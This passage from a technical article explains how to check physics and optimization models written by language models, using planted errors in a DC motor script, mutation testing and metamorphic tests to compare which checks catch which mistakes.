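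The system in *Model Discovery Agent* keeps several candidate equations, weights them by how well and how simply they explain the data, and asks a language model for new ones when all of them fit badly. In one chemistry example, the true reaction rate depended on the starting substance, an inhibitor, the amount of enzyme and the temperature. After 15 experiments, the leading equation contained the true law multiplied by three extra factors, one each for a second substance, the product and the acidity. The equation passed because the score counts only predictions, and its predictions were accurate enough, but it would mislead an engineer who read it to learn what influences the reaction.

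Yao and colleagues trained a language model to write the equation directly from the numbers. The training formulas were random expressions, to which they assigned physical quantities until the dimensions matched. During training, an equation with inconsistent dimensions earned no reward, however well it fitted the data. Such training can teach consistent dimensions, but not which laws hold. On a collection of physics formulas from Richard Feynman's lectures, the method found the exact form of 58%. Recall may account for some of that, because these formulas are in many textbooks. Abhyankar and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B recovered 17 of their 63 systems when the prompt included the names of the quantities, and only 2 when it did not.

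When a model contains an unknown function, rather than just an unknown parameter, even perfect data may not determine it. *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models* (Loman and colleagues, 2026) extends identifiability to unknown functions and identifies broad classes of equations in which these functions cannot be recovered uniquely. For example, if a motor drives a fan, and friction and air resistance are both unknown functions of speed, measurements of the motor determine only their sum. A language model that reports a separate formula for each has made up how that sum divides between them.

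Benchmarks can also overlook that the data may not distinguish between two explanations. Wiemann and colleagues found that language models often predicted motion in strange simulated worlds accurately but explained it badly. Shetty and Braga-Neto re-examined the eleven worlds that are public. In two of them, explanations scored highest if they named a "fractional operator" instead of a power law, although in these worlds the two describe the same force and no permitted experiment can distinguish them. In one of the two, the force was proportional to 1/r². All 15 entries with accurate predictions in these two worlds failed on the explanation (each entry is an average over five runs of one language model). In worlds where the data settled the question, 5 of 9 such entries failed, so the language models' explanations were often wrong even when the benchmark's question had an answer.

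## Which check finds which error in one motor model

To compare the checks, we can put five errors into the script for the base motor, one at a time, and run every check on each faulty version. The motor runs without a load, and the table gives its steady state.

| Error | Change in the script | Speed | Current | Power from the supply | Heat in the winding | Power lost to friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
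| None | | 461.5 rad/s | 0.923 A | 22.15 W | 0.85 W | 21.30 W |
| Missing back-EMF | the term k w is gone from the voltage equation | 12,000 rad/s | 24 A | 576 W | 576 W | 14,400 W |
| Reversed friction | k i + b w instead of k i − b w | 500 rad/s | −1.0 A | −24 W | 1 W | −25 W |
| Misread constant | the datasheet's 50 mN m/A becomes 50 N m/A | 0.48 rad/s | about 1 µA | 23 µW | almost 0 | 23 µW |
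| Split constant | U = 12 V, R = 0.5 ohm, L = 0.25 mH, back-EMF constant 0.025, torque constant still 0.05 | 461.5 rad/s | 0.923 A | 11.08 W | 0.43 W | 21.30 W |
| Doubled friction | b = 2e-4 N m s | 444.4 rad/s | 1.78 A | 42.7 W | 3.2 W | 39.5 W |

The next table shows which checks find which errors. The last row lists the information that each check needs.

| Error | Units | Specification | Bounds | Power balance | Dissipation sign | Measured speed and current |
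|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing back-EMF | missed | found | found | found | missed | found |
| Reversed friction | missed | found | found | missed | found | found |
| Misread constant | found only if "milli" stays with the number | found | missed | missed | missed | found |
| Split constant | missed | found | missed | found | missed | found only with another electrical value |
| Doubled friction | missed | found only if b is listed | missed | missed | missed | found |
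| *Needs* | the unit of every number, from its source | a complete and correct list of equations and values | the sign of each parameter and a formula for the top speed | every way that power enters or leaves | which parts can only lose power | the real motor, a tachometer and an ammeter |

### The reasons behind the entries

A dimension check finds none of the five errors, because all five scripts have consistent dimensions. Deleting the k w term leaves three terms that are all voltages, and the other four errors change only a sign or some values. Unit-aware software catches the misread constant only if somebody copies the unit prefix from the datasheet along with the number.

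**Specification.** A complete specification exposes every error because it contains the right answer. But datasheets often omit the friction coefficient b, and without it the specification can't be used to check the value 2e-4.

**Bounds.** Every parameter in the five scripts is positive, so limits on signs find no errors. A limit on speed finds two, the missing back-EMF and the reversed friction. An unloaded motor cannot settle above U / k = 480 rad/s, because at that speed the back-EMF cancels the supply voltage, and both of these scripts exceed that limit. The other three stay below the limits calculated from their own values. A range of typical torque constants for small motors would also flag 50 N m/A, although that value is physically possible.

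A **power balance** check finds errors in two of the five scripts. In the script without the back-EMF, 576 W enters the motor and 14,976 W leaves. In the script with the split constant, 11.1 W enters and 21.7 W leaves. The other three scripts balance, so the check misses the reversed friction in one of them.

The **dissipation sign** check finds only reversed friction, which makes a part supply power that it should lose. It does not find the missing back-EMF, because the friction in that script, at 14,400 W, is far too large but has the right sign.

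**Measurement.** With a tachometer accurate to 1% and an ammeter, an engineer can detect every error except the split constant.

The misread constant may also crash the simulation. With k = 50, the simulated current and speed oscillate about 36,000 times a second before they settle, and the Euler method diverges unless its time steps are shorter than 40 nanoseconds. A solver that adjusts its own time steps remains stable and returns 0.48 rad/s.

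### A valid model of a different motor

The script with doubled friction passes every internal check, meaning every check based only on the script and general physical laws. Its dimensions match, its parameters are positive, and its 42.7 W of input equals 3.2 W of heat plus 39.5 W of friction. As with the inductance of 5 mH, more internal checks would not help, because the script describes a motor that could exist. Rejecting it requires a datasheet for the particular motor or a measurement of it. The tachometer shows that the real motor turns faster than the script predicts, and, as with the worn motor, the current indicates that the error is in the friction rather than the resistance.

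The split constant has the opposite problem. Like the drive-train model that created energy, it reproduces the measured speed and current exactly. To expose it by measurement, an engineer needs one more electrical value from outside the script:

- A voltmeter at the supply reads 24 V, not 12 V.
- An ohmmeter across the winding reads 1 ohm, not 0.5 ohm.
- If the engineer disconnects the motor and turns its shaft at 461.5 rad/s, the terminals show 23.1 V, not 11.5 V.
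- With a 1-ohm resistor in series, the real motor runs at 444.4 rad/s, while the script predicts 428.6 rad/s.

The resistor works because its value is known in real ohms, whereas the script has halved every electrical quantity of its own.

The power balance and the two measurements together find all five errors, even without a specification.

### Measuring detection power

We can measure a check's detection power by planting known errors and counting how many it finds. Software engineers call this mutation testing and each altered program a mutant. Researchers use artificial errors because the full set of real faults in a program is usually unknowable (Just, Jalali et al., 2014).

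On the motor, a complete specification finds all five errors, the two measurements find four, the bounds and the power balance find two each, the dissipation sign finds one, and a plain dimension check finds none. These counts depend heavily on the choice of errors. If one script had contained L i instead of L di/dt, the dimension check would have found that error.

Three further details affect the score. Some changes have no effect, such as writing k w + R i for R i + k w. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs*, follow the usual practice and leave these equivalent mutants out, so the score is

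errors found / (errors planted − equivalent mutants).

Tolerance also affects which errors a check finds. *Examining random and designed tests* defines its score for a given tolerance and notes that some code mistakes cause little or no error in the output. If an engineer measures only the motor's speed and accepts deviations of up to 10%, the measurement finds two of the five errors. At 5% it also finds reversed friction, and at 1% doubled friction. Hook and Kelly (2009) report in *Mutation Sensitivity Testing* that tightening the tolerance of tests on scientific code often helps more than adding tests.

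A tolerance can also be too tight. Li and colleagues describe a neural network that solves an equation whose solution must be zero at the boundary. A properly trained network gave 0.0005 there. A tolerance of 0.0001 would reject this correct program. Raising the tolerance to 0.001 would accept it, but would also accept any real boundary error of the same size. A check that rejects every script finds every error, so evaluations must report the false alarm rate along with the detection rate.

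Planted errors can also help estimate how many real ones remain. In an example from Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, testers find 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the program had 219 / 0.73 = 300 real faults, and 81 remain. But if the testers found only half of the real faults, 219 remain.

### What a battery of tests can never find

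Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, worked out mathematically which errors a set of tests must miss. They studied optimization models, which state what to minimise or maximise and within which limits, such as the cheapest mix of trucks and vans that can deliver 500 parcels. Their tests change the numbers, solve the problem again and compare the results:

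- More capacity must never make the result worse.
- Setting an essential capacity to zero must leave no solution.
- Making one activity extremely expensive must have the same effect as removing it.
- Swapping all the data of two interchangeable items must change nothing.

Each test follows from a theorem, so a correct optimization model cannot fail it, a property called soundness. Similar rules apply to the base motor. For example, doubling the friction coefficient must slow the motor, but in the script with reversed friction the speed rises from 500 to 521.7 rad/s.

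Li and Hai prove that three kinds of error can escape such tests. The first is harmless, such as doubling every cost, which leaves the cheapest plan unchanged. The second is an extra constraint that has no effect at any tested setting. In the motor script, a false current limit of 30 A would go unnoticed if no test drew more than 24 A. The third is a constant factor on a single number, as in a unit error, the doubled friction or the misread constant. Tests that vary one number at a time cannot find it, because the result still moves in the right direction. Swapping interchangeable parts can expose such a factor. If a truck's cost is ten times too high, for example, the total changes when the truck and van trade places. The base motor, however, has no interchangeable parts to swap.

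They also prove that a popular shortcut cannot be sound. The shortcut is to change a capacity drastically and report a missing constraint if the result barely moves. But the result also barely moves in a correct model if that capacity was never scarce. By the same logic, a tester would flag the correct motor script because changing its inductance doesn't affect the steady speed.

Li and Hai measured how well their tests detect errors by planting 6,947 errors in 326 correct optimization models. They ran the tests with and without a reference listing the constraints the model should contain, and compared them with their own version of the shortcut, using a threshold of 5%.

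| Planted error | Tests with a reference | Tests without one | Threshold shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimises instead of maximising, or the reverse | 100% | 100% | 56.4% |
| Constraint points the wrong way | 73.3% | 49.6% | 63.6% |
| Constraint missing | 42.9% | 0% | 86.8% |
| One number ten times too large | 38.8% | 38.5% | 78.4% |
| Everything to be optimised doubled | 0% | 0% | 54.9% |
| No error | 0% | 0% | 54.9% |

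The shortcut finds more errors in most rows, but it also rejects over half of the correct models. Without a reference, the sound tests never detect a missing constraint, because nothing in the remaining model shows that it should be there. In the motor model, however, conservation of energy connects the voltage and torque equations, so the power balance reveals the missing back-EMF without a specification.

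Comparing results with a known right answer would also have missed some errors, because 23.8% of the 5,545 planted errors that the tests could in principle detect left the optimal value unchanged. The tests found 40.4% of the errors that left it unchanged.

Language models did surprisingly well as judges. On a smaller set of 132 faulty and 60 correct models, five votes by DeepSeek-V4-flash found 93.2% of the errors, with false alarms on 11.7% of the correct models. The sound tests found 47.7% of the errors without a false alarm. After Li and Hai set aside the 24 errors that no such test could detect, the judge alone found 105 of the remaining 108, and adding the tests raised that to 106. The tests' main advantage was therefore that they gave proof, since a failed test identifies the number and the rule that the model broke. The judge was just as confident when it flagged an error wrongly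 as when it was correct.

### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

A detection score is useful only if the planted errors resemble those language models make. There is fairly good evidence that planted errors can resemble real ones in ordinary software. *Is mutation an appropriate tool for testing experiments?* found that errors planted by fixed rules (mutants) resembled real faults, while errors planted by hand seemed harder to detect. *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) reports that Just and colleagues also found support for using mutants in place of real faults, with limitations. The five motor errors were chosen by hand, so the checks may look weaker than they are.

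Standard mutation tools cover physical errors less well. They make small edits, such as replacing a plus with a minus. Li and colleagues had three language models write errors that require scientific knowledge, for instance swapping an integration method for a less accurate one. Only 15 of the 292 errors also appeared among 1,250 mutants from a standard tool. Using a language model doesn't guarantee more realistic faults, though. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) notes that mutants from earlier methods had limited similarity to real bugs, and proposes a system to improve this.

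Li and colleagues then tested 12 small scientific programs with checks for properties such as conservation and convergence. On average, checks aimed at the property an error was meant to break found 27.5% of the errors, and other checks found 6.1%. The checks found nothing in 45 of the 60 combinations of program and property. The study missed all four targets the researchers had set in advance, so these averages are a rough guide at best.

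On planted errors, the specialised checks scored only about ten percentage points higher than general ones from the literature. The comparison on real defects is more informative. The specialised checks found all 30, while the general ones missed most of them. The researchers had selected defects that the specialised checks could detect, so 30 out of 30 is not a general success rate. But the result does show that two checks with similar scores on planted errors can differ a lot on real ones.

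MooseBench includes errors that language models actually made as well as planted ones. The verifier by Song and colleagues left only 0.7% of the planted changes undecided. Of the 348 runnable files that three language models wrote from the request alone, 46 (13%) had no confirmed violation but at least one item it could not decide.

The drop in performance from planted errors to real output was even larger for Li and Hai's tests. With real output, a language model has to read the role of each number from the problem text, for example whether 200 is a capacity or a cost. When Qwen2.5-7B did this and also wrote the optimization models, the tests flagged 27.6% of the models with a wrong optimal value and 27.6% of those with a correct one, so an alarm gave no indication of whether the value was right. About three quarters of the alarms on models with a correct value came from misread roles, and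 most of the rest were on models with other genuine defects. A stricter rule, which skipped a test if the model used the number in a different role, cut the alarms on models with correct values from 155 to 13, but it also reduced the share of wrong models found from 27.6% to 15.9%. The theorems behind the tests still hold, but their guarantees apply only if the roles are correct.

Planted errors also arise differently from real ones. A researcher plants an error after somebody else has written the tests, so the error is independent of the tests. When a language model writes both the script and its tests, the same misunderstanding can enter both, as Hamdi and colleagues found in structural mechanics. A company that uses language models for motor scripts would learn more by running its checks on the wrong scripts it has received than on planted errors.

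### An order of checks

Suppose the power balance takes one second and rejects two out of five faulty scripts, while a test on the real motor takes a day and rejects four out of five. Dividing the time by the chance of rejection gives 2.5 seconds for the power balance and 1.25 days for the motor test. If the checks were independent, running them in ascending order of this ratio would find the first error in the shortest average time. But the checks overlap, so each should be judged only by the errors that earlier checks miss. After the power balance, the dissipation sign check also finds reversed friction, and the speed limit check then finds nothing new.

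Some checks also have to come before others for the results to make sense. Roy, in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, notes that estimating numerical error is pointless while the code still contains mistakes that affect it. Fitting has to wait as well, because a fitted friction coefficient can hide a missing back-EMF. For a script like the motor's, this leads to the following order:

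1. An engineer confirms the specification, including what the supply holds constant and which values are still unknown.
2. A program checks the units and compares the script with the specification, without running it.
3. One simulation run tests the bounds, the power balance and the dissipation signs.
4. A few more runs test smaller time steps and limiting cases.
5. A sensitivity analysis shows which uncertain parameters matter for the intended use.
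6. Measurements on the motor determine those parameters, and a change that the engineer did not use for fitting tests the result.

Confirming the specification comes first, even though it takes an expert's time, because a wrong specification makes the comparison harmful, as the MooseBench repairs showed. After any repair, the checks should start again from the second step, since a repair can introduce a new error.

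A review by a second language model fits after the third step. It can point out suspicious lines, but its approval should not replace a later step. Whether its false alarms are acceptable depends on how much a missed error costs relative to reviewing an alarm. In Li and Hai's calculation for the models generated by Qwen2.5-7B, their own tests were worth running once this ratio exceeded 1.41. Above about 1.75, the threshold shortcut had a lower total cost than their tests, despite its many false alarms. The ratio is usually far higher in engineering, so a noisy check can be worth running if somebody investigates its alarms before changing the script.

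### What still needs an expert or an experiment

Roy ranks an expert's opinion on whether the output looks right as the least rigorous way to verify code. For the motor, an expert could accept either 500 or 444.4 rad/s, since both look reasonable. An expert is more useful for deciding things that no program can derive from the script: what the physical model is for, which effects it may leave out, how much error is acceptable, and whether an alarm comes from a fault in the script or in the specification.

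Other decisions require measurements on the real motor. No document gives the friction coefficient of a worn bearing, and the equations do not show whether friction grows with speed or with its square. Measurements at steady speed barely distinguish these two laws, so a better experiment is to disconnect the supply at full speed and let the motor coast. After one second, it turns at 170 rad/s if friction is proportional to speed and at 231 rad/s if friction is proportional to speed squared, a difference that even a cheap tachometer can detect.
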